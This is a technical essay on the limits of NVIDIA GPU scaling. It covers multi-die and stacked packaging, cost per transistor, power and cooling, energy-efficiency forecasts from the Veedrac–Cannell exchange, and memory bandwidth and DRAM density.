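NVIDIA sold boards with more than one GPU die long before the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues list four data-centre examples, including the K80. A relatively slow switch on the circuit board connected the K80's two dies, so programmers had to treat them as separate GPUs and divide the work between them. The total transistor count of such a board therefore overstates how many transistors one program can easily use.

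A link between the B200's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the 8 terabytes per second that the GPU can read from its memory. Each die can therefore use data in the other die's memory without the link becoming the main bottleneck. NVIDIA also presents the pair to programmers as a single GPU, so it is reasonable to count all 208 billion transistors as one device, though data takes longer to cross between the dies than to move within one.

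A link this fast needs thousands of very fine wires, which an ordinary circuit board can't provide. NVIDIA uses a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS-L, which places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a shared base layer. Small pieces of silicon embedded in this layer carry the densest wiring between neighbouring chips.

The base layer can be much larger than any one die. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, describes Rubin as a "4x reticle" design (about 3,400 mm²), compared with 3.3x (about 2,800 mm²) for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Rubin still has only two main dies, but its package must also hold chiplets and eight memory stacks. SemiAnalysis points out that moving the communication circuits onto chiplets frees space on the main dies for computing. A larger package can therefore raise performance even when the number of main dies stays the same.

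Large packages tend to bend because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA added a stiffening frame to Rubin's package and redesigned its metal lid, partly to keep the package flat.

Bending in the base that holds the dies may already have stopped the next increase in die count. NVIDIA had planned to give Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, four main dies and 16 memory stacks in one package. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled this version about three months after presenting it, and that the replacement would be half the size and half as fast. The report attributed the change to manufacturing concerns, according to *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026). *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026) adds that, with the four dies in a two-by-two layout, the base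 reportedly bent in several directions, so the dies didn't make full contact with it and signals couldn't get through.

NVIDIA had not commented on the cancellation when 龙 wrote, and some readers objected that it was old news. A 1 April report by TrendForce (2026) supports them, citing a Taiwanese newspaper that said TSMC was still planning for a two-die Rubin Ultra on an improved 3 nm process and that the number of wafers NVIDIA had ordered was unchanged.

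A four-die Rubin Ultra would have had about 670 billion transistors. With two dies on a 3 nm process, it will probably have little more than Rubin's 336 billion. NVIDIA therefore loses most of a doubling in transistors per device. Making that up would take 3.6 years at the rate its GPUs have recently gained density.

TSMC is developing a possible solution that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers for the base layer. According to 龙, the first panels would measure 310 by 310 mm and later ones up to 750 by 620 mm. But TSMC was aiming for mass production between late 2028 and the first half of 2029, too late for Rubin Ultra's planned launch.

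The cancellation matters less to someone buying a whole data centre, because four dies in two packages have as many transistors as four dies in one. One reader quoted by 龙 argued that the total number of dies hadn't changed. The main drawback is that links between packages are slower than links within one. Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3.6 terabytes per second, about a third of the bandwidth between the B200's two dies.

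NVIDIA has changed what it counts as one GPU. In 2025, according to Chu and colleagues, it counted each main die as a GPU, so it called a rack with 72 Rubin packages "NVL144". Shortly before the official launch in January 2026, it went back to counting packages and renamed the rack "NVL72". By the 2025 definition, a Rubin GPU has 168 billion transistors, which is only 2.1 times as many as the H100, rather than the 4.2 times obtained by counting the whole package.

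### Stacking dies

Manufacturers can also stack dies. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that NVIDIA will do this in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. They expect the design to resemble the one AMD has used since the MI300X of 2023, in which small computing dies sit on larger dies that handle cache and communication.

Stacking adds silicon without making the package much wider. It shortens connections, since data can travel straight up or down instead of across the base layer. Stacking also lets a manufacturer use its most expensive process only where it helps. AMD makes the lower dies on an older process because their circuits would not shrink much on a newer one.

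So far, stacking has not given AMD a higher transistor count than NVIDIA. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* lists 185 billion transistors for AMD's MI355X and 208 billion for NVIDIA's GPU of the same year, which has no stacked processor dies. Stacking could add more transistors than this comparison suggests, because each new layer could in principle hold as many as the one below it, but heat limits how many layers of busy logic a designer can stack.

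Stacking raises the number of transistors per square millimetre of package, but every layer is another piece of silicon that the manufacturer has to print and pay for. Its cost is therefore closer to that of adding a die than to that of fitting more transistors on each die.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Extra dies add transistors but don't make each one cheaper. The cost per transistor falls only when transistor density rises faster than the wafer's price per mm². From the A100 to the H100, density rose by 50%, so the cost per transistor fell only if the price per mm² rose by less than 50%.

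Analysts disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper, or whether they have. Constantin uses figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28 nm process and by the 3 nm process had risen back to its level of around 2005. Google's Milind Shah finds that it has stayed flat since 28 nm. Patel and Chen place the break in the late 2010s, but they write only that costs stopped falling at the "classic" pace, so slower declines could have continued.

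Khan and Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, got a more optimistic result for most of this period. In 2020 they estimated TSMC's price per wafer on each process and the cost of making a chip with a fixed number of transistors. The wafer price rose from about $2,900 at 28 nm to $9,300 at 7 nm and $17,000 at 5 nm. The cost of the chip fell by about half between 28 nm and 7 nm, then rose slightly at 5 nm.

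The results below combine their wafer prices with the actual transistor densities of NVIDIA's GPUs. They ignore defects and the unusable edge of the wafer. Because NVIDIA's 4 nm processes are refinements of 5 nm, the results treat them as 5 nm.

| GPU | Estimated wafer price | Density (millions per mm²) | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (28 nm) | $2,900 | 12.9 | $3.20 |
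| P100 (16 nm) | $4,000 | 25.1 | $2.20 |
| A100 (7 nm) | $9,300 | 65.6 | $2.00 |
| H100 (4 nm) | $17,000 | 98.3 | $2.40 |
| B200 (4 nm) | $17,000 | 130 | $1.80 |

On these estimates, NVIDIA's cost per transistor fell by roughly 40% between the K40 and the B200, or about 5% a year, compared with 20–30% a year for the industry earlier. It rose by about a fifth between the A100 and the H100, although Khan and Mann found it nearly flat between 7 nm and 5 nm. Khan and Mann assumed close to the full 1.8-fold gain in logic density that TSMC advertised, while NVIDIA achieved only 1.5-fold. Some of the disagreement among analysts may likewise come from considering different companies' chips.

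Khan and Mann estimated all of the prices for 2020, when TSMC had largely paid off its 28 nm equipment and its 5 nm equipment was new. This makes the old process look cheap and the new one expensive, so comparing each process at its launch would show a larger fall in cost. On the other hand, the estimates leave out the cost of designing a chip, which has risen sharply and which a company has to recover from the chips it sells.

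The disagreement may matter little for GPU prices. At $2.40 per billion transistors, the silicon in an H100 costs about $200, or perhaps twice that after allowing for defects, while the finished GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the price covers memory, packaging, other parts, research and NVIDIA's profit. Buyers could get more transistors per dollar even if silicon stopped getting cheaper, for instance if competition reduced NVIDIA's margin.

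The number of transistors per dollar seems to have grown over the long run, though far more slowly than the number per GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPU rose by 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025. Over the same period, the transistor count rose by 37% a year, from 681 million on the C870 to 208 billion on the B300. Transistors per dollar therefore grew by about 12% a year.

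Cost per transistor seems to have risen from Blackwell to Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for the Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. That is 1.94 times the cost for 1.62 times the transistors, or about 20% more per transistor. These figures include memory, networking, electricity and the building, so they don't show that the silicon itself became more expensive. The B300 version of Blackwell has the same number of transistors as the GB200's GPU but costs $2.36 an hour.

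In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as its predecessor, so each operation costs roughly 20% more. In FP4 it is 3.5 times as fast, and each operation costs about 45% less. The cloud company CoreWeave ran early tests of the language model DeepSeek R1 in FP4 on a pre-production Rubin rack. Ibarra and colleagues calculated from these tests that Rubin's output cost about a third less than the GB200's at low speeds per user, and about two-thirds less at higher speeds. NVIDIA achieved these savings with faster low-precision arithmetic and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth, which more than made up for the higher cost per transistor.

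## Power limits on using more transistors

Extra transistors make a GPU faster only if it has enough power to run them and its cooling can remove the heat. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, and NVIDIA has roughly tripled the rated power to run them. For decades, chipmakers could add transistors without increasing power because smaller transistors used proportionally less of it.

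### Dennard scaling

A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches, because switching charges or discharges its gate and the wires attached to it. The power a chip spends on switching is

P = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of transistors that switch in a clock cycle, often around 10%. Capacitance is the charge the gates and wires hold per volt, and frequency is the clock speed. Voltage has the largest effect because it is squared, so lowering it by 10% cuts power by 19%.

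In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that a chip's power per square millimetre stays the same if a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of its transistors and lowers the voltage in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their paper. If dimensions and voltage both fall by 30%, capacitance also falls by 30% and the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area.

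*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, points out that manufacturers never followed these rules exactly. Still, for about 30 years designers could count on the next process to solve many of their power problems. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's Law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

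The rules stopped working in the 2000s, when voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, so a designer who lowers the supply voltage has to lower the threshold too or accept a slower chip. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts can increase this leakage up to tenfold.

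*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1,000 nm features to about 10% at 100 nm. Fin-shaped transistors have since cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 volts keeps leakage acceptably low and 0.3 volts drives enough current. Rambus, a chip technology company, explains that manufacturers can no longer hold power constant between generations and still get the full gain in performance.

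Wires add to the problem because the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues think charging wires now probably takes more energy than switching transistors. By their figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as a 16-bit FLOP.

### When density doubles but energy falls by 30%

Suppose a new process doubles density and cuts capacitance by 30%, while the voltage stays the same. Each operation then takes 30% less energy. A chip of the same size can do twice as many operations per cycle, but this takes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much power. If the cooling can't handle any more heat, the designer has to leave some of the chip idle or slow it down:

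| Choice | Share of chip in use | Clock speed | Voltage | Power | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything at full speed | 100% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.4× | 2.00× |
| Leave part of the chip idle | 71% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.0× | 1.43× |
| Lower the clock | 100% | 0.71× | 1.00× | 1.0× | 1.43× |
| Lower the clock and the voltage | 100% | 0.89× | 0.89× | 1.0× | 1.79× |

Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay idle "dark silicon". Lowering the clock and voltage together works much better than leaving silicon dark, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. The last row assumes that voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, so power falls with the cube of clock speed. Real chips follow this relationship only roughly, and not at all near the threshold voltage.

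This also can't continue for long. After three such generations, a chip with eight times as many transistors would be 5.7 times as fast if its voltage kept falling, compared with 2.9 times at a fixed voltage. But by then, a chip that started at 0.7 volts would be at the practical minimum of 0.5 volts.

### The exchange under Veedrac's essay

In a 2021 comment on Veedrac's essay, Jacob Cannell argued that power already limited GPUs more than transistor count did. In his view, doubling density without doubling energy efficiency would only produce more dark silicon. He thought this was why NVIDIA had been dividing its chips into specialized parts, such as matrix units and ray-tracing hardware, which don't all have to run at once. He also doubted that stacking logic would help, because of the heat.

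Veedrac replied that top graphics cards run well past their most efficient operating point. Doubling a card's power would make it much less than twice as fast, and halving the power would slow it only slightly. NVIDIA sells the same chips in laptops, where they use less power and do more work per watt. A designer with more transistors could therefore run them all more slowly and still get more total performance, as in the last row of the table above. He also thought that much better cooling was possible if chips came to need it.

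Cannell objected that clock speeds had barely changed and would probably stay fixed, in which case doubling the transistors at the same efficiency would double the power. Veedrac agreed that exponential growth would soon use up the limited room for lowering clock speeds. He claimed only that GPUs hadn't used it up yet.

They also disagreed about why NVIDIA builds specialized hardware. Veedrac said this hardware does more work per transistor as well as per watt, so it would make sense even with unlimited power. He noted that NVIDIA's GPUs can run ray-tracing hardware and ordinary cores at the same time. Matrix units greatly increased 16-bit speed per transistor, which supports his view, though they clearly saved power too.

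NVIDIA rated one version of the H100 at 700 W and another at 350 W, and the 350 W version has 76% of the 700 W version's peak 16-bit speed. The gap is probably wider under sustained load, because a card with less power is less able to hold its peak clock. Still, the last part of the H100's performance evidently takes a lot of power, as Veedrac said.

### A model of power-limited chips

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also used their model of chip hardware to estimate how much a power limit reduces the benefit of large chips. Their baseline was a 25 mm² chip made at 45 nm, and they assumed a 1 GHz clock. Without a power limit, an 800 mm² chip made at 5 nm would have about 1,000 times the baseline throughput. With an 800 W limit, it would have only about 300 times the baseline.

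By their formulas, the 5 nm chip would have about 104 billion transistors, of which about 32 billion could be active at 800 W, leaving about 70% inactive.

NVIDIA later built almost exactly this kind of chip, the H100, with a 700 W limit. Its transistor count times its clock speed is nearly five times what the 2019 model's formulas allow at that power. Even if heavy work slowed the chip to 1 GHz, the product would still be more than twice the predicted maximum. The model relied on projections for 5 nm that were much too pessimistic, at least for GPUs.

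### Rated power and cooling

NVIDIA has also allowed its GPUs to use much more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked thermal design power (TDP), the heat output that a GPU's cooling must handle. TDP grew by 8.6% a year in NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPUs, from 171 W for the C870 in 2007 to 1,100 W for the B300 in 2025. It grew by only 4.6% a year across all 102 data-centre GPUs, because standard expansion cards can't draw more than about 300 W without special power supplies.

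GPU power has grown much faster recently, from 400 W to 2,300 W in six years, or 34% a year, according to 钟 (2026) in *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷*. The higher figure is for Rubin, which NVIDIA originally announced at 1,800 W. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial source for the increase and suggests that NVIDIA wanted a clear lead over AMD's MI455X, which should use about 1,700 W. The extra power would let Rubin sustain higher clock speeds and keep more of its circuits running at once, which implies that 1,800 W was not enough to run the whole chip at full speed.

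Both figures may be correct. NVIDIA still assumed 1,800 W per GPU for one Rubin system in its June 2026 datasheet. Hashrate Index lists two power settings for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, about 190 and 230 kW. The difference is about 560 W per GPU, close to the 500 W gap between 1,800 and 2,300 W.

| GPU | Year | Rated power (W) | Watts per mm² of main die | 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | 8-bit TFLOP/s per watt |
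|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,100 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Rubin, lower power | 2026 | 1,800 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Rubin, higher power | 2026 | 2,300 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.6 |

(These are dense peak speeds. Both Rubin rows use the same peak, so the lower-power row may be too favourable. NVIDIA also sells a version of the B300's chip at 1,400 W, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025).)

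Under Dennard scaling, power per square millimetre would have stayed constant. It rose two- to threefold from the A100 to Rubin, although part of the rated power goes to memory beside the main dies.

Air can't carry away this much heat from such a small area. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an NVIDIA article (Parker, 2026), explains that Rubin systems have no fans and use liquid to cool every chip and networking component. The coolant enters metal plates on the processors at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Removing 2,300 W with that 10-degree rise takes only about 3.5 litres of coolant per minute. Outdoor radiators can often cool coolant this warm without refrigeration. The head of a cooling company that works with NVIDIA told Parker that liquid cooling "became mandatory" above a certain power per chip.

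Better cooling may still improve performance. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* reports Frore's claim that LiquidJet can make Rubin up to 15% faster. Frore sells the product, so it has an interest in making this claim.

Veedrac was therefore right that better cooling would let GPUs keep using more transistors. Cannell had cited the 250 W version of the A100 as evidence that power limited data-centre GPUs even more than gaming cards. Five years later, buyers were accepting data-centre GPUs that used about nine times as much power. Cannell was also wrong to expect clocks to stay fixed, since NVIDIA raised the rated clock by almost half between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090.

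But Cannell was right that energy efficiency would fall behind transistor count. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose fourfold, in line with transistor count, but power rose 2.6- to 3.3-fold, so speed per watt improved only 1.2- to 1.6-fold. Measured in doublings, higher power accounts for 68–85% of the speed gain. From 2007 to 2025, it accounts for only about a sixth of the 16-bit growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in top GPUs.

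Gaming cards have done somewhat better. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 W, compared with 350 W for the RTX 3090. The newer card has 3.3 times as many transistors and 2.9 times the peak FP32 speed, but only 1.8 times the speed per watt. If limited to 350 W, it would probably be a little more than 1.8 times as fast as the 3090, because it would run more efficiently at lower power.

### Power for the whole building

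Someone buying thousands of GPUs may run out of power for the building before reaching the limit of any one chip. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) observes that NVIDIA now presents electricity, rather than silicon, as the scarce resource. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA gave Rubin's performance for a 100 MW site, which it said could hold 40,000 GPUs. *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls the power available to the building and its racks "the ultimate constraint" on these chips.

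That plan leaves 2.5 kW per GPU for everything, including CPUs, networking and cooling. At the lower of the two rack settings, the racks alone would need about 106 MW. NVIDIA avoids needing that much by not always reserving each rack's maximum power, and by moving power to the racks that need it. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), smoothing out the peaks cuts a rack's maximum power in training by 13%. NVIDIA expects this and other measures to allow up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply.

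However, NVIDIA's quoted speed for the site, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in dense FP4, is the peak of one GPU multiplied by 40,000. The GPUs probably couldn't all reach that peak at once on 100 MW. An operator with limited power may still benefit from buying more GPUs and running each one below its maximum. This applies Veedrac's argument about chips to a whole building.

The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. Ho and colleagues calculated that, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the GPU's $30,000 price. At the same rate, a 2,300 W Rubin GPU uses 23 cents of electricity an hour, about 6% of the estimated $3.57 an hour it costs to own and run. Buyers have therefore had good reason to build more power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre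 has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Operations per joule

One watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues cite a historical trend in which computers' operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The slowdown fits the end of Dennard scaling.

Epoch AI found a similar recent rate for GPUs in FP32, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years for GPUs in general and every 3.0 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading AI chips, including Google's. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's top GPUs grew 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, but their rate includes the gain from the one-time switch to 16-bit matrix units.

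In 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that by 2028 standard GPUs and similar chips would reach about 10 times as many operations per joule, and a 10% chance of about 100 times. He later divided the tenfold gain into a factor of about two from manufacturing and five from better low-precision matrix units. Veedrac said he was more pessimistic.

In his retrospective four years later, Veedrac gave an interim estimate of 2.9 times for both 16-bit arithmetic and 8-bit integer arithmetic, which he got from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The same rate would give about eight times by 2028. He warned that the forecast was hard to grade because chips had moved so much of their work to shorter number formats.

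Rubin's efficiency gain over the A100 depends heavily on the number format. It does 2.2 to 2.9 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, so it adds nothing to Veedrac's interim estimate. For 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is five- to sixfold if the A100's 8-bit integers count as equivalent to FP8. From 8-bit arithmetic on the A100 to FP4 on Rubin, the gain is 10- to 12-fold. Cannell explicitly included gains from low-precision hardware, so his tenfold forecast has arguably already come true, although the gain at 16 bits is less than a third of that.

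### How far efficiency could rise

Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could never perform more than 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. They based this estimate on the combined energy of switching transistors and charging wires.

For the transistors, they started from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit and raised it to allow for reliable operation. They assumed that each FP4 operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The low end comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The high end allows for control circuits and a larger share of transistors switching. For the wires, they estimated capacitance, length and voltage in future designs. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges to get a distribution of possible limits.

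The distribution has a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Voltage is one of the main uncertainties. Ho and colleagues allowed for 0.1 to 0.6 volts, which changes the energy spent on wires by a factor of 36. If chips can't go below 0.5 volts, the true limit is probably well below their central estimate. But they excluded reversible computing, which would recover energy that chips now lose as heat, and other unconventional designs.

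They estimate that the H100's efficiency is a factor of 207 below the limit. The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so they assumed that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Scaling Rubin's 16-bit efficiency the same way puts it a factor of 130 to 170 below the limit. But Rubin's actual FP4 efficiency is only 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, a factor of 240 to 310 below the limit. Rubin does about nine times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in 16 bits, rather than the assumed sixteen, so designers still have room to make short formats more efficient.

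If efficiency improves by 40% a year, closing the FP4 gap would take 16 or 17 years. Veedrac thought density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. At the central estimate of the limit, a chip with 100 times as many transistors could run all of them on today's power. But if the limit is one-fifth of that estimate, GPUs could become only about 50 to 60 times as efficient, and the densest chips in Veedrac's range would need more power or some dark silicon.

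## Memory limits on using more transistors

Even a GPU with enough power to run every circuit can leave most of its arithmetic units idle, because they have to wait for data from memory. When Rubin uses 16-bit numbers to generate text for a single user, this wait limits it to at most about half a percent of its peak speed, so doubling the number of arithmetic units would not produce the text any faster.

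GPUs use SRAM on the processor and DRAM on separate chips. TSMC's *Memory* puts DRAM at about a tenth of SRAM's speed, but a DRAM cell is smaller, so a GPU can have far more DRAM than SRAM. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of DRAM, and any data that doesn't fit in its SRAM has to come from that DRAM.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the effect of memory with a rule called the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched)

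Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. The FLOP per byte depends on the task, and a program that does ten operations for each byte it fetches can do at most ten times as many operations per second as the memory delivers bytes. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls peak speed divided by bandwidth the "machine balance", which is the FLOP per byte a task needs to reach the peak. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 PFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, so its balance is 208 FLOP per byte.

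Memory doesn't limit Rubin's speed on the large matrix multiplications in training. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 1.1 trillion FLOP. The GPU reads two matrices and writes one, which moves about 400 megabytes at two bytes per number. That is about 2,700 FLOP per byte, 13 times what Rubin needs to reach its peak speed. Memory could support 52 PFLOP/s, so the limit is the GPU's peak of 4 PFLOP/s. In practice, training runs reach only 20–70% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI, partly because of other delays such as communication between GPUs.

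When generating text, by contrast, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU reads all the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and does one multiplication and one addition with each. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the GPU does one FLOP per byte read. At that ratio, Rubin can reach only 19.2 TFLOP/s, or 0.5% of its peak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights, which take at least 0.84 milliseconds to read, so one user can get at most about 1,200 tokens per second.

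A model can read a prompt much more efficiently than it can write a response because it processes many prompt tokens together, using each weight for all of them. *FengHuang* (2025) found that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP when writing as when reading. Memory can still limit some of the work of reading. *Sangam* (2025) puts attention, the step that relates each token to the others, at 15 to 250 FLOP per byte, below the H100's balance of about 296.

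A faster clock doesn't speed up text generation for a single user either. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that lowering the clock on NVIDIA's H200 slowed the matrix multiplications used to read the prompt, but those used to generate text for a single user were waiting for memory at any clock speed.

### Measured speed for one user

Real GPUs can fall well short of even the memory limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs. On one of the models, with a short context, the L4, a low-power card with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of its limit, while the H100, with 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. The H100 took nearly 15 milliseconds per token, compared with about 4 at its memory limit.

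Chen blames the time the CPU spends starting each small step of the calculation, which doesn't shrink when the GPU's memory gets faster. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of steps once and had the GPU replay it, which made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. The difference fits the explanation, but the H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds per token, so these delays account for less than a third of its gap. Chen used standard PyTorch, and a system tuned for the H100 might do better.

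### Bandwidth and transistor count

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 22.6% a year across NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, while 16-bit speed grew 62.3%. Compute per unit of bandwidth therefore grew 32.5% a year. After ten years at that rate, a program would have to do about 17 times as many operations per byte to reach peak speed. For the fastest GPU of each year, compute per unit of bandwidth grew 30.2% a year.

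Most of the memory problem seems to come from matrix units and shorter formats, rather than from adding transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that FP32 speed per unit of bandwidth had levelled off on ordinary cores before matrix units took over. Comparing bandwidth with transistor count shows the same thing:

| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bytes per second per transistor | FLOP per byte needed for peak, 16-bit | 8-bit | FP4 |
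|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 0.73 | 48 | 29 | – | – |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2.04 | 38 | 153 | 306 | – |
| H100 | 3.35 | 42 | 296 | 591 | – |
| B200 | 8.0 | 38 | 281 | 563 | 1,125 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 57 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

From the P100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 26-fold and transistor count 22-fold. Tasks limited by bandwidth could therefore have sped up at least as much as transistor counts rose, which is enough for Veedrac's argument. But this depended on progress in memory, which won't necessarily continue just because processors get more transistors.

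The FP4 column also overstates the problem, because a 4-bit number takes up only half a byte. The work needed to reach the peak, counted per number read from memory instead of per byte, rose from 591 FLOP on the H100 in FP8 to 912 on Rubin in FP4, or about 11% a year.

### High-bandwidth memory

NVIDIA has kept bandwidth growing mainly by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several DRAM dies and connects them to the processor beside them through a very wide interface. Graphics cards use GDDR, a cheaper type of memory mounted on the circuit board. NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU with HBM, the P100, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best GDDR model of the previous generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth has since grown by 26.8% a year on HBM models, about 14 percentage points faster than on GDDR models.

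The newest generation in use is HBM4. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that each Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks and that NVIDIA ships more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 GPUs. That comes to at least 576,000 stacks a month.

HBM4 has fallen short of NVIDIA's first target, though. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s in January 2026. Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA later "quietly edited" the specification. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* puts the new figure at 19.2 TB/s and reports that NVIDIA also cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s.

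NVIDIA cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% but left its peak FLOP/s and transistor count unchanged. The cut lowered the maximum speed of any task limited by memory bandwidth by the same 13%. Rubin now has 2.4 times the B200's bandwidth, down from the roughly 2.8 times that SemiAnalysis reported before the cut. NVIDIA reduced total bandwidth by 26% in a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs.

NVIDIA has also announced a custom version of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* compares it with HBM4E, the standard successor to HBM4.

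### DRAM density

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with one transistor to control access. The capacitor needs enough surface area to hold a charge that can be read reliably, so if its footprint shrinks, it has to be taller. Veedrac wrote in 2021 that capacitors would soon be about 100 times as tall as they were wide, and that DRAM would therefore become an obstacle sooner than transistor density. In 2025, he estimated that DRAM density was still doubling about once a decade, faster than he had expected.

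DRAM density is growing by only 7% a year, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity on NVIDIA's top GPUs grew by 29.8% a year. To keep capacity growing that fast, NVIDIA would have to put 21% more DRAM silicon on each GPU every year, doubling the amount in less than four years.

This is expensive, and capacity has recently stalled. Rubin has no more memory than the B300. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has moved its next GPU from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of eight. With the same dies, each stack would hold a third less data. Its bandwidth need not fall, because the width of a stack's connection doesn't depend on the number of dies in it.

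Manufacturers hope to make 3D DRAM, which would have many layers of cells within one die, as flash storage already does. HBM, by contrast, stacks separate, ordinary dies. 3D DRAM could raise density without making each cell smaller. Veedrac considers the plans increasingly strong, but 3D DRAM isn't yet in products. He had expected a new kind of memory to replace DRAM, but by 2025 most candidates had "gone quiet".

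### Why SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking

Four of the six transistors in an SRAM cell form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing. Designers made logic smaller partly by removing fins from its transistors, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor, so they could not be shrunk this way.

The strengths of the transistors in a cell also have to be balanced. Making the access transistors weaker relative to those that hold the bit makes reading more reliable but writing harder (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). Designers can't fine-tune this balance if they can only add or remove whole fins. Tiny transistors also vary at random, and a large cache has hundreds of millions of cells that all have to work at the same voltage.

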